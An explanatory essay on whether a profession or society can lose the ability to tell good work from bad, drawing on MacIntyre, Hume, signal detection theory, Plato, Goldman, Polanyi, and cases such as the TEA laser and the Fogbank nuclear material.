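# The verifier problem: whether a society can lose the ability to tell good work from bad, and how that would show up

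## What the ability to judge work consists of, and what losing it would mean

The verifier problem is the possibility that a workshop, a profession or a whole society loses the ability to tell good work from bad, and with it the ability to notice the loss. It can arise wherever people have to judge work, from wine to building safety. Philosophers and economists have written about parts of the problem, mostly under other names.

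The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre opened his book *After Virtue* (1981) with an imaginary case of such a loss. The public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Mobs burn laboratories and kill physicists, and a political movement takes power, ends science teaching and imprisons or executes the remaining scientists. Later, people want science back, but they have only accounts of experiments without the theories that gave them meaning, instruments nobody knows how to use, and torn pages from articles. They use these to build something they call physics, chemistry and biology. Adults argue about relativity and phlogiston (a theory of burning that chemists had dropped by about 1800) as if either might be true. Children memorise what remains of the periodic table, and almost nobody realises that none of this is science.

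MacIntyre was writing about moral language. He thought that modern people use words like "duty" and "wrong" much as his imaginary revivers use "mass", keeping the vocabulary after the practice behind it has gone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes a comparison he often made to Polynesians who told European visitors that certain acts were taboo but could not explain why, because they had lost the reasons behind their own customs. His remedy was a return to Aristotle. Many philosophers reject his argument, but the imaginary case is useful even if he was wrong about morality. It separates a field's words, books and titles from the ability to tell whether work in that field is good, even though the two usually occur together.

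Losing the ability to judge work would be hard to notice. Someone who cannot tell a sound experiment from a worthless one will struggle to tell a competent examiner from an incompetent one, and so may not notice that the examiners have got worse. In Palladium's *Why Civilizations Collapse*, the essayist Samo Burja even calls the loss invisible. MacIntyre's catastrophe is violent and nearly total, but the ability could also be lost without a catastrophe if skilled judges retire without successors, stop practising, or stop hearing how their judgements turned out.

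### Producing work and judging it

In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), the economist Li Gan separates execution, which produces a first version of something, from evaluation, which decides whether that version is correct and fit for use. Evaluative skill is the ability to make that decision well in a given field. Most jobs mix the two, and the line between them is blurry. When four people independently scored 200 job tasks for how much execution each involved, they disagreed substantially.

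Some work is far easier to judge than to produce. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a while to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A long mathematical proof falls in between. Checking it is normally far less work than finding it, which may have taken years, but a reader who wants to be sure without a computer's help still has to work through every written step. Other things are much harder to judge than to produce. Wei points out that anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it does a population any good takes years. Advice about raising children or saving for old age is even harder to judge, because the results take decades to arrive and by then much else has changed.

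Preparation can make work easier to judge. A person who knows no mathematics can mark a mathematics contest if they have the correct answers. An answer key, which researchers often call a gold standard, is an independent record of which items are good or bad. The marker doesn't need skill in the subject, but whoever made the key usually did.

The difficulty of judging work also depends on what the judge has to establish. Confirming a fault that somebody else has pointed out is often easy, but establishing that a program or a bridge design has no serious fault requires checking all of it. A field can therefore seem full of able judges when only a handful of people find the faults and everybody else recognises them afterwards.

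### What good judges have

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume listed five qualities that make one critic better than another: delicacy (the ability to perceive small ingredients in a mixture), practice, comparison, freedom from prejudice, and good sense. A critic who lacks any one of them makes a particular kind of error. A critic without delicacy notices only the most obvious features. One who has never compared works of different quality admires trifles, because even a crude painting has some bright colour and some likeness, and only people who have seen better paintings find it crude.

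By practice, Hume meant mainly looking at many works of one kind, repeatedly and attentively. Gan suggests that people learn to evaluate work largely by producing it, because they do the junior work, make mistakes and find out what a correct result requires. If Hume is nearer the truth, a critic who never paints can stay sharp by visiting galleries, but if Gan is, a profession that stops doing its own routine work also stops replacing the people who can judge it. Either way, much of the skill is probably tacit knowledge, which its holders cannot fully put into words.

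Judges use the skill to compare work with a standard, which is whatever their field counts as good work. The standard may be a written code or only a shared sense among the field's members of what is acceptable.

Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* to show how skill relates to proof. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron, and everyone else laughs at them. When the cask is empty, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom, which proves both men right. Hume's main point is that if nobody had emptied the cask, the two men would have tasted just as well and the people laughing would have been just as dull, but this would have been harder to show.

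In many fields, judges rarely have an answer key to check work against. They may instead get outcome feedback, which is information about how the work they judged turned out. A weather forecaster gets it the next day, while someone who approves pension plans may never get it. Without a key or feedback, people tend to rely on a proxy, a visible feature such as a credential or a polished style that stands in for quality. A proxy works as long as it correlates with quality, but checking whether it still does requires someone who can judge quality directly.

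### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose two editors review the same 100 unsound and 100 sound manuscripts. The strict editor rejects 80 of the unsound ones and 20 of the sound ones. The lenient editor rejects 50 of the unsound ones and 5 of the sound ones. A publisher who looks only at the unsound manuscripts that got into print, 20 from the strict editor and 50 from the lenient one, will conclude that the lenient editor is a much worse judge.

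Signal detection theory explains why that conclusion is wrong. According to Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), psychologists can apply the theory wherever people have to tell two kinds of thing apart. It assumes that every manuscript gives the editor an impression of how bad it is. Unsound manuscripts seem worse on average, but the impressions vary, so the bell curves for sound and unsound work overlap. The editor picks a cut-off, or threshold, and rejects everything that seems worse. The distance between the centres of the two curves is the editor's sensitivity, or how well they separate good work from bad. Appalachian State University's *Theory of Signal Detectability* explains that sensitivity and threshold are independent measures.

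The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (read "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of bad work caught) − z(share of good work wrongly rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% is at 0, 80% at 0.842, 20% at −0.842 and 5% at −1.645. The strict editor's d′ is 0.842 + 0.842, or about 1.68. The lenient editor's is 0 + 1.645, or about 1.65. The two editors are almost equally good at telling sound manuscripts from unsound ones, but the lenient editor needs stronger evidence before rejecting one.

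A third editor, whose skill really has declined, rejects 50 of the unsound manuscripts and 20 of the sound ones. This editor's d′ is 0.84, about half that of the other two, but this editor accepts as many unsound manuscripts as the lenient one. The two differ only in how many sound manuscripts they reject, and that number is hard to get because rejected work tends to disappear from view.

The University of Birmingham's notes on detection theory give another measure alongside d′, the share of correct decisions, but it doesn't avoid this problem. On the pile above, the strict editor is right 80% of the time and the lenient one 72.5%. If only one manuscript in ten were unsound, the strict editor would still score 80% but the lenient one would score 90.5%, so their ranking would reverse even though neither editor had changed.

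The same confusion can make a group appear to have improved. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff must find errors by themselves after an automated checker fails. If the staff wrongly flag 5% of the good work, they catch 21.5% of the errors. If they wrongly flag 20%, they catch 50.6%. The detection rate more than doubles, but d′ comes to about 0.86 in both cases, so the staff are no better at telling good work from bad.

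The simple formula for d′ assumes bell curves of equal width. When that assumption fails, moving the threshold can change d′ somewhat. Calculating d′ also requires knowing which manuscripts were really unsound, so it is only as reliable as those classifications.

### Four changes that look alike from outside

Suppose a city's building inspectors now pass buildings that inspectors would have failed thirty years ago. They may have lost the skill to recognize a dangerous crack. They may recognize it as well as their predecessors did but have lowered their threshold for passing a building because the city is short of housing. The building code may have changed, and they may be applying the new standard perfectly. Or they may write accurate reports, but the office ignores the reports and promotes whoever passes the most buildings.

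These problems need very different remedies. An instruction can move a threshold back within a week, whereas lost skill may take years of training to rebuild. For inspectors whose judgments are ignored, a different employer would help more than training. If the standard itself has changed, no remedy may be needed.

Skill and threshold are separate in the arithmetic, but in practice a judge's skill can affect their threshold. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) examined why radiologists who see similar patients diagnose pneumonia at different rates. The study covered more than 4 million potential cases, and differences in skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed ones, according to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of the three economists are fellows. Researchers had usually attributed the different diagnosis rates to preferences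 alone, which would mean that radiologists differed only in their thresholds and that those who diagnosed more patients missed fewer cases. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, radiologists seem to regard a missed pneumonia as worse than treating a healthy patient, so the less skilled among them diagnose more people to be safe. A group of judges that becomes stricter may therefore have become less sure of what it is looking at, and ordering radiologists to diagnose at the average rate would remove a precaution that makes sense for the less skilled.

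A changed standard creates another problem, because every answer key assumes a standard. If today's inspectors are scored against the code of thirty years ago, their d′ will drop even if their eyes are as good as ever. Hume thought that many differences of taste between ages and countries were blameless, and that nobody should throw out portraits of their ancestors because of the ruffs. But he did not extend this tolerance to morals. He thought that a poem that shows cruelty without condemning it has a real defect. He therefore needed to distinguish change from decline, but anyone who does so belongs to one of the periods being compared. MacIntyre's thesis has the same problem. He saw the wreckage of a moral practice, but a defender of modern ethics can answer that the standard changed, and for good reasons.

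MacIntyre's later chapters help explain the case of the ignored inspectors. He distinguished goods internal to a practice, which people can get only by doing it well, from external goods such as money and prestige. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of a child who learns chess to win candy. While the child wants only candy, cheating makes sense whenever it works, but once the child cares about chess itself, cheating defeats the purpose. Hospitals, universities and companies hand out mostly external goods, and they can end up rewarding people who judge badly even while people who judge well still work there. This is probably the most hopeful of the four situations, since an outsider who asks the right people can still get a sound verdict, though that may change if those people give up and stop practising.

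### A person, a profession, a society

Colleagues who read the same scans can notice when one radiologist gets worse, but if a whole profession gets worse at about the same rate, its members go on agreeing with one another. Detecting that decline requires something other than comparing members' judgments.

A profession can also be on its way to losing the skill while each of its members is as good as ever. In Gan's model, when the number of beginners falls, the number of senior evaluators stays the same for as long as a beginner takes to become senior, and then it falls too. Gan says this prediction is untested. If it holds, measuring the skill of today's experts would give no warning of the loss.

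Hume trusted time to correct a society's judgments. He held that fashion may lift a bad poet for a while, but later readers see through him, and that Homer still pleased readers after two thousand years. This works only if later readers can judge, and in MacIntyre's story they cannot. Societies have lost skills that few people held. Palladium cites the collapse at the end of the Bronze Age, around 1200 BC, and attributes the loss of writing to the fact that only a small elite could read. Linear B, the script used in Greece, did die out, but scribes in Egypt and Assyria kept working, so writing did not vanish from the whole region. The people in Greece who could read died without teaching enough others, so the skill was lost without anyone having to forget it. When the Greeks became literate again some centuries later, they used an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians.

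## Why people outside a field cannot easily keep its standards for it

About 2,400 years ago, Plato wrote an argument that outsiders can't notice when a whole profession has got worse, even though they might seem better placed to do so than its members.

### Whether only a doctor can test a doctor

Plato's *Charmides* is a conversation about temperance, a virtue that for the Greeks included self-knowledge as well as self-control. Critias, an Athenian aristocrat who later led a brutal oligarchy, proposes that temperance is a "science of science", meaning knowledge of what is knowledge and what isn't. If rulers had such a science, they could find the people who understood each job, give the job to them and stop everyone else from meddling. Socrates asks whether it would even help them tell a doctor from an impostor. His argument goes roughly like this:

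1. Sciences differ from one another by their subjects, and the subject of medicine is health and disease.
2. To find out whether a man knows medicine, one therefore has to examine him on health and disease.
3. That means asking whether what he says about them is true and whether what he does about them is right.
4. Nobody can answer either question without medical knowledge.
5. Critias's science has only science as its subject, so it contains no medical knowledge.
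6. A person who has Critias's science and nothing else therefore can't tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one, or who wrongly believes he is one.

Socrates concludes that craftsmen can recognise only others in their own craft. At most, the temperate person will know that the doctor knows something, but not what.

In the dialogue, Socrates aims the argument at Critias's definition, but the first four steps don't depend on anything Critias said. They apply equally to a health minister, a judge or a patient. Socrates suggests that a general understanding of knowledge might still help people learn faster and examine others in subjects they have also learned themselves.

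Critias accepts the fourth step immediately, but he probably shouldn't. It is plausible for what the doctor says, since a layperson can't check a diagnosis, but less so for what the doctor does, because a layperson can often see whether the patient got better. Socrates also moves from saying that a judge of doctors needs medical knowledge to saying that the judge must be a doctor. But Hume's good critic doesn't have to paint, and a retired nurse might judge surgeons well without being able to operate. Socrates also wants a way to sort all true doctors from all false ones, while most people only need to do better than chance when two doctors disagree.

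### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up this more modest task and traced it to the *Charmides*. He asked whether a novice, who has no opinions about a field or no confidence in them, can have good reasons to trust one apparent expert more than another when the two contradict each other. Scientists who assess their colleagues have an easier problem, because they can start from their own views of the subject. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might make it less so.

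Suppose a town council has to decide whether to close an old bridge. An engineer named Ames says the bridge is unsafe, and another named Moss says it will last twenty years. None of the councillors knows any engineering.

Outsiders can start with the arguments. When two engineers, Ames and Moss, give conflicting testimony about metal fatigue, outsiders can't check what either says, but they may notice that Ames replies to everything Moss says, while Moss never answers her. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that Ames knows more. Quick, polished answers are much weaker evidence, since a witness can be coached to give them.

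The councillors can also ask other engineers. How much this helps depends on how those engineers form their opinions. Suppose Ames condemns 80% of unsafe bridges and 20% of safe ones. Her verdict is then four times as likely if the bridge is unsafe as if it is safe, and a councillor who started at even odds should now be 80% sure that it is unsafe. If X is her verdict and Y is a colleague's agreement with it, the evidence from both together is:

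[P(X if unsafe) ÷ P(X if safe)] × [P(Y given X, if unsafe) ÷ P(Y given X, if safe)]

If the colleague is as accurate as Ames and inspects the bridge independently, the second bracket is also four. The product is sixteen, and the councillor should be about 94% sure. If the colleague repeats whatever Ames says, the second bracket is one, because he would have agreed with her either way. Goldman compares such people to a guru's followers, a thousand of whom add nothing to the guru's own opinion. A colleague who follows Ames only some of the time also adds nothing if he is as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right.

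The third kind of evidence is what "meta-experts", people who assess experts, think of Ames and Moss. This includes degrees and licences, which Goldman treats as another form of agreement because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. A licence may reassure a council that worries about Ames in particular, but it won't help much if the council worries that engineers in general have got worse.

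Interests are easier to check. If Moss works for the company that collects the bridge's tolls, the councillors can see the conflict of interest without knowing any engineering. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies pay for studies of their more promising drugs, and a novice can't tell how much. A bias that everyone in a field shares is even harder to detect, because there is no unbiased expert in the field to compare the others with.

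Finally, the council can look at track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of the five. He argues that novices can sometimes judge these without understanding the subject, because a question they can't answer at one time may be easy for them later. In 2000, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can see that the car now runs. Luck is an especially poor explanation for a correct answer when a question has a huge number of possible answers, such as how to land a spacecraft on the moon. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, those experts can vouch for their students and for others in the field.

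### Why using the evidence may already take expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use all of this evidence and often learn true things that way. But he doesn't think it can show novices whether they were right to trust their sources, because using it well takes the expertise they lack.

If Moss is good at arguing, he will have an answer to everything, and it takes an engineer to tell a good answer from one that only sounds good. The council could count how many other engineers disagree with him, but it would need to know whether they think independently. Even good specialists should rely on one another to some extent, and a bridge inspector who refused to use anyone else's data on steel would do the job worse. Levy points out that the right amount of deference varies even between branches of one science, and that outsiders don't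 know what it is. So if Moss says that his critics agree only because the profession punishes dissent, the council can't easily refute him.

Outsiders have a similar problem with credentials, since people on both sides of a long-running dispute usually have impressive ones. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaigners who cast doubt on climate science. Those campaigners also accuse climate scientists of having a financial interest, and many scientists' salaries do depend on winning grants. Levy thinks the two kinds of money distort research to different degrees, but that it takes knowledge of how the research works to see why.

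He is also less optimistic about track records. If a car stops properly after a mechanic replaces the brake pads, this shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if the council closes the bridge on Ames's advice, nobody will find out whether the bridge would have fallen.

In some disputes, experts can't agree on what happened. Whether COVID lockdowns did more good than harm depends partly on how many deaths an economic slowdown causes. Levy cites one estimate that the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another that it caused more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries. But other research finds that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. Experts disagree here even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count, so novices can hardly be expected to settle the question.

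Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field judges a question in another, as when a virologist judges whether a lockdown is worth its economic costs. Levy argues that if trained people are unreliable outside their own fields, novices who choose between experts are unlikely to do better. In his view, the five kinds of evidence extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a person with a degree, and someone who trusts a particular news channel will trust the experts it invites. Both may reason equally carefully and still reach opposite conclusions, because they started out trusting different institutions.

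### Results that anyone can read

This objection is much weaker against eclipse predictions. If an astronomer names the day and the hour, people can go outside and look without first trusting a university or a newspaper. Levy accepts that some records are this easy to read. He replies that disputes about them don't last, so if a record could have settled a question, people would usually have used it already.

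That is probably right about public controversies. But a society may also want to check whether its astronomers are still competent when nobody is arguing about it, and anyone can see whether an eclipse happens when they predicted. In fields like this, people can start by trusting experts whose results they can see for themselves, and then trust others whom those experts vouch for. Levy seems to be right about the other four kinds of evidence, and about track records in fields where results are slow, disputed or hidden.

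Few track records are as easy to check as a predicted eclipse. Counting cured patients is not a reliable way to judge a doctor, because people recover from many illnesses without treatment. This helps explain how doctors who bled their patients kept their reputations for some two thousand years. Goldman notes that a patient who is treated, or a machine that is repaired, should improve faster than one left alone, but comparing the two groups fairly also takes skill.

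Whether an engineer's bridges are still standing is a weak test of the engineer, because even bad engineers' bridges rarely collapse. Suppose that bridges approved by good engineers collapse at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, and bridges approved by bad engineers at 1 in 1,000. If a good engineer and a bad one each approved fifty bridges ten years ago, the good one has a 95% chance of having had no collapses, and the bad one has a 61% chance. A council that starts at even odds and learns that none of an engineer's bridges have collapsed should put the chance that the engineer is good at only about three in five.

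Even a perfect track record is evidence only about what was tested. Ptolemy could predict eclipses with a model that put the earth at the centre of the universe. Anyone who checked his predictions could have confirmed that they were reliable without discovering that the sun does not go round the earth.

When people do see results, they may need very little expertise to find good judges. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) ran a simulation using probability estimates that 376 Americans gave for 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them false. Each simulated agent gives the answers of one real person and starts with an urn holding one ticket for every agent, including itself. In each round, an agent takes a random claim, draws a ticket from its urn and compares its estimate with that of the agent on the ticket. It then adds a ticket for whichever of the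 two was closer to the truth, or for itself if they tied. Over many rounds, the agents increasingly consulted the more accurate among them, without looking at credentials or reasoning about anyone's reliability. This happened faster when they pooled their tickets.

But the program reveals the true answer in every round, and without that answer no agent would know which ticket to add. The agents also reward whoever did better, even if that person isn't good. If all 376 people had been poor judges, the least bad of them would still have collected the most tickets.

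### Testing an ability the tester lacks

In 1774, an English dairy farmer named Benjamin Jesty inoculated his wife and two children with pus from a cow with cowpox, because dairy farmers knew that people who had caught cowpox didn't get smallpox. His family stayed free of smallpox through several later outbreaks. Louis XV of France died of it the same year. John Wentworth's essay *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) uses the two men to argue that money can't always replace knowledge. If the king had offered a fortune for protection, he would have had no way to tell Jesty from the faith healers and snake-oil sellers. Paying for lessons wouldn't have helped, because some teachers would have taught him to make snake oil. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* returns to the example and argues that as people get richer, they are held back more by a lack of things money can't buy, such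 as knowledge. Wentworth's main advice is to learn the field at first hand, which is close to what Socrates concluded.

Louis XV's position wasn't quite that hopeless. Doctors in England had been inoculating people with smallpox itself since the 1720s, and his grandson, Louis XVI, was inoculated within weeks of taking the throne. Louis XVI could judge the procedure by other people's results without understanding why it worked.

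A reader of Wentworth's essay suggested a way to test an ability without having it. For example, a colour-blind woman could test a friend's claim that one of two balls is red and the other green, even though they look identical to her. She hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again, and the friend has to say whether she swapped them. If he is bluffing, he has a one in two chance of being right each time, a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row, and about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row.

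The same method would work on a wine taster, or on a dealer who claims to tell an artist's drawings from copies. The tester needs two items that supposedly differ and a way to shuffle them, and must take care not to give clues. This answers part of the *Charmides*, but the tester learns only that someone else knows something, which Socrates had already allowed that the temperate person could know. As the reader acknowledged, the trials show that the friend can tell the balls apart but not how he does it, and he might be relying on a scratch.

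A building inspector who can no longer tell strong beams from weak ones could therefore still pass the shuffled trials. If he can tell rusty beams from clean ones, he will get every trial right, even if he has no idea which beams would break. The trials show only that he can detect some difference between the beams. To find out whether he can detect a difference in strength, the tester needs an answer key that identifies the strong beams.

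Somebody also has to choose what to test. In the same discussion, one reader proposed hiring a lock-picker who shows on video how easily he can open popular locks. Anyone can see that he is good at it. But another reader pointed out that the locks may not be the weakest part of a building's security, and a buyer who doesn't understand security may never ask about the rest.

### After the last competent judge

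Suppose the last engineers who can recognise a bad bridge design all retire in the same year. Younger engineers can still follow the manuals, but none of them can tell when a manual doesn't fit the case. Some years later, the town council again has to choose between two engineers who disagree.

When two engineers disagree, one of them will still win the argument. Winning used to be evidence of skill because skilled engineers tended to win, but now there are none. The younger engineers may still give good answers to questions that their teachers settled. In the handbook chapter *Experts*, Grundmann describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but gets answers to people's questions from a friend who is a famous mathematician. Max is almost always right, but Grundmann argues that he is no expert because he can't work anything out himself. If the friend died, Max could go on repeating old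 answers, and an outsider would notice nothing until a new question came up.

Agreement among the younger engineers would stay useful for about as long. They learned from the same teachers and use the same manuals, so their shared opinion largely repeats what those teachers thought. It is worth something while people build the kinds of bridge the teachers understood, but might be worth very little once builders start using a new material. Methods that estimate judges' accuracy from their agreement wouldn't help the council, because they generally need judges whose mistakes are independent.

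Licences would lose their value more gradually. A licence issued before the retirements shows that a competent examiner thought its holder could apply the manuals, while a later one shows only that its holder satisfied an examiner who couldn't judge designs, and the council can't tell the difference. If engineers qualify at 25 and retire at 65, the last holders of the older licences will retire after forty years.

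The council could keep investigating conflicts of interest indefinitely, since it never needed engineers to find out who pays whom. But this would only help it decide whose opinion to discount. An engineer with no stake in the tolls may still be unable to recognise an unsafe bridge.

Track records would be the most useful evidence left, but old work can keep them looking good for a long time. Astronomers, for example, have already published tables of eclipses up to the year 3000. At least two solar eclipses happen somewhere in the world every year, and the public could watch the predictions come true for centuries after the last person who could calculate them had died. To notice the loss, someone would have to ask for something that isn't in the tables, such as the path of a newly discovered comet.

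The loss would also go unnoticed for years in bridge building, and for even longer in pension advice. If a country has 10,000 sound bridges that collapse at the earlier rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, it averages one collapse a year. If its engineers then add 100 bad bridges annually, and these collapse at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, after ten years there are 1,000 bad bridges and the average has risen to two collapses a year. But even before the decline, about a quarter of years would have had two or more collapses by chance, so people might see nothing unusual unless somebody counted the new bridges separately.

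Levy would rather improve the signals novices rely on than teach novices to choose better. He wants experts to be more visible than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions to endorse claims that have been properly checked. This could help a great deal while some people can still tell experts from charlatans. Once those people are gone, novices would be in charge of the signals. Buyers couldn't fix the problem by paying more for good work either, if they couldn't recognise it.

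A society in this position could still learn from results, as dairy farmers learned about cowpox without help from doctors. How long this took would depend on how quickly the results arrived and how clear they were, and people would have to learn about bridges from the ones that collapsed.

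## How the skill of judging is passed on, and how that fails

Most engineers learn from older engineers how to recognise a bad bridge, long before they see one collapse. The older engineers can write down part of what they know, such as the load a beam will carry, but not all of it. A profession that lost every skilled member might therefore not be able to recover from books alone.

### Skill that people can't put into words

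Michael Polanyi gave the best-known argument that written rules alone can't pass on a skill. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* recounts that he started out as a physical chemist. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, which pushes the bicycle upright again. Physicists can work out how sharp the turn has to be at a given speed and angle of lean. Hardly any cyclists know the formula, and a person who memorised it would still fall off, because riding takes tacit knowledge that the formula doesn't supply.

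Polanyi thought that judging work also depended on tacit knowledge. He called this connoisseurship and found it in wine tasters, tea tasters and doctors. He described a medical student who watches a radiologist discuss chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches between them, and the radiologist seems to be making things up. After a few weeks of listening and looking at new cases, the student starts to see the lungs and eventually signs of disease in them, and can only then understand what the radiologist is saying.

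If nobody can write full instructions for a skill, people have to learn it by example. Polanyi concluded that an art unused for a generation is completely lost, usually for good. He pointed to scientists who had used microscopes and chemistry to try to make a violin as good as Stradivari's, and failed.

The violins turned out to be a poor example. In 2014, Claudia Fritz and colleagues reported a blind test in which ten soloists played six old Italian violins, five of them by Stradivari, and six new ones. Six of the soloists chose a new violin for an imaginary concert tour, and as a group they could tell old from new no better than chance. Polanyi had a better example from Hungary, where he watched an imported machine for blowing light bulbs fail for a year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. The Hungarians lacked the know-how to use the machine,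 but they could see that the bulbs were bad, so they knew they still had something to learn.

### How a learner's judgement moves

Suppose Ruth, a trainee building inspector, walks round an old warehouse with an inspector who has done the job for thirty years. They stop at a crack.

1. Ruth says whether she thinks it is dangerous before she hears his opinion.
2. She says it's harmless. He says it's dangerous, because the wall on one side stands slightly proud of the other.
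3. She doesn't know how much "slightly" is, so she runs her thumb across the crack until she feels the step.
4. At the next crack she checks for a step, finds a tiny one and condemns the wall. He tells her that this one is only uneven plaster.

After several hundred cracks, Ruth agrees with him about most of them, including some that neither could easily describe. If he had just told her she was too lenient, she might have changed only her threshold. Her sensitivity improves when she learns to feel a difference between two cracks that used to seem the same.

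This can fail because Ruth never sees enough cracks, which might happen if AI takes over the junior work, or because the inspector is too busy to correct her. It can also fail when both of them do everything properly, because he corrects her towards his own opinion and not towards the truth. Suppose he is right about 90% of cracks, and Ruth ends up agreeing with him about 90% of the time, with her disagreements falling at random. She is right when they agree and he is right, or when they disagree and he is wrong:

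0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

If Ruth trains somebody equally well, that person will be right about 76% of the time. The fifth inspector in the line will be right about 66% of the time, even though each agrees with their teacher as often as Ruth did with hers. An exam that compared trainees with their teachers would show no decline.

*A Polanyian Appraisal of Outcomes Assessment* (Moleski, 2019) draws on Polanyi to defend connoisseurship in education against teaching that relies only on what can be measured. A written test would probably miss much of what Ruth learned in the warehouse. But a college that relied only on its teachers' opinions couldn't detect a slow decline like the one among the inspectors. To stop that decline, somebody would occasionally have to open up a wall and check the work inside.

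### Copying a laser

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had developed. *The TEA Set* (1974), his paper on the study, reported that no team succeeded using only written sources. Every team that built a working laser had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from a go-between who knew about the laser but had never built one didn't work, and some teams failed even after talking to a successful builder.

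One difficulty was that the wires between certain parts had to be short. A circuit diagram doesn't show length, and builders didn't always realise it mattered. A visitor to a working laboratory could copy the layout without either side knowing that the visitor had learned something important. Some laboratories also kept information from their competitors, so tacit knowledge wasn't the only reason the articles were insufficient.

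None of these teams needed an expert to tell them whether they had succeeded, because a working laser could vaporise concrete. Collins found that success was much harder to judge for physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. Joseph Weber announced in 1969 that he had detected them, and others built detectors and found nothing. To know whether a detector was good, they needed to know whether there were waves to detect, but to find that out they needed a good detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Physicists could partly escape it by feeding a detector artificial signals of known strength. A generation of physicists who forgot how to build a good gravitational-wave detector might report that there were no waves, whereas if they forgot how to build a TEA laser, they would find out the first time they switched one on.

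### Bomb designers without tests

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article on tacit knowledge and weapons design that people might, in one sense, uninvent the atomic bomb if its designers retired without training successors. Designers at the American weapons laboratories told them that computer models of an explosion were only approximations. It took years of experience to judge how far a new design could depart from a tested one before the model's predictions became unreliable.

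Their historical evidence is weaker. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and British scientists had worked on it at Los Alamos, yet the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until 1949 and Britain didn't test one until 1952. But both countries spent much of that time producing plutonium, so we can't tell much from the dates about how hard the design was to learn. A government that wanted to build the bomb again would also know that it was possible and have far better computers than the first designers had.

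The end of testing may be a bigger problem for the designers' judgement than retirement. Until the last American test explosion, in 1992, a designer could predict how a weapon would perform and then test the prediction. Gusterson (2005) divides the history of training at the weapons laboratories into three periods, which he calls charismatic, routine and virtual, and links the changes partly to the loss of the laboratories' central experiments. Young designers can still compare a simulation with the records of an old test, but they can't explode a new design to check their predictions. The old records will probably help most with weapons similar to those already tested. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes its efforts to preserve weapons knowledge in a research centre and to change how it teaches the subject.

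### Fogbank

Some American nuclear warheads contain a classified material codenamed Fogbank. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, that sits between the warhead's two stages. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines.

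The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had largely lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that the NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the production plant, except for a small pilot plant. It considered a substitute in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier warhead project warned that this kind of assumption is often wrong.

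The NNSA planned to spend two years relearning the process in a new plant, but the plant opened about a year late, which left half the time. After 2003 it also moved the money for practising in the pilot plant to other weapons, and did less of this work than planned. In March 2007, it found problems with the final batches. A crash effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year late.

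The cause turned out to be that the new Fogbank was too pure. According to The War Zone, which draws on a 2009 article from Los Alamos, the material needed a certain impurity to work, and the original makers had relied on it without realising. The new team reconstructed the process from historical records, but modern purification removed more of the impurity. The team then worked out how much the material needed, and began to add that amount deliberately and monitor it.

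The original makers could therefore produce good Fogbank without fully understanding why it was good. Better records might not have revealed the role of the impurity, because nobody would have thought to write it down, and interviews with the retired staff might not have revealed it either. Polanyi's cyclist has the skill in his own body, but making good Fogbank depended partly on an impurity that the makers had left in an ingredient. The team that recovered the process came to understand it better than its inventors had.

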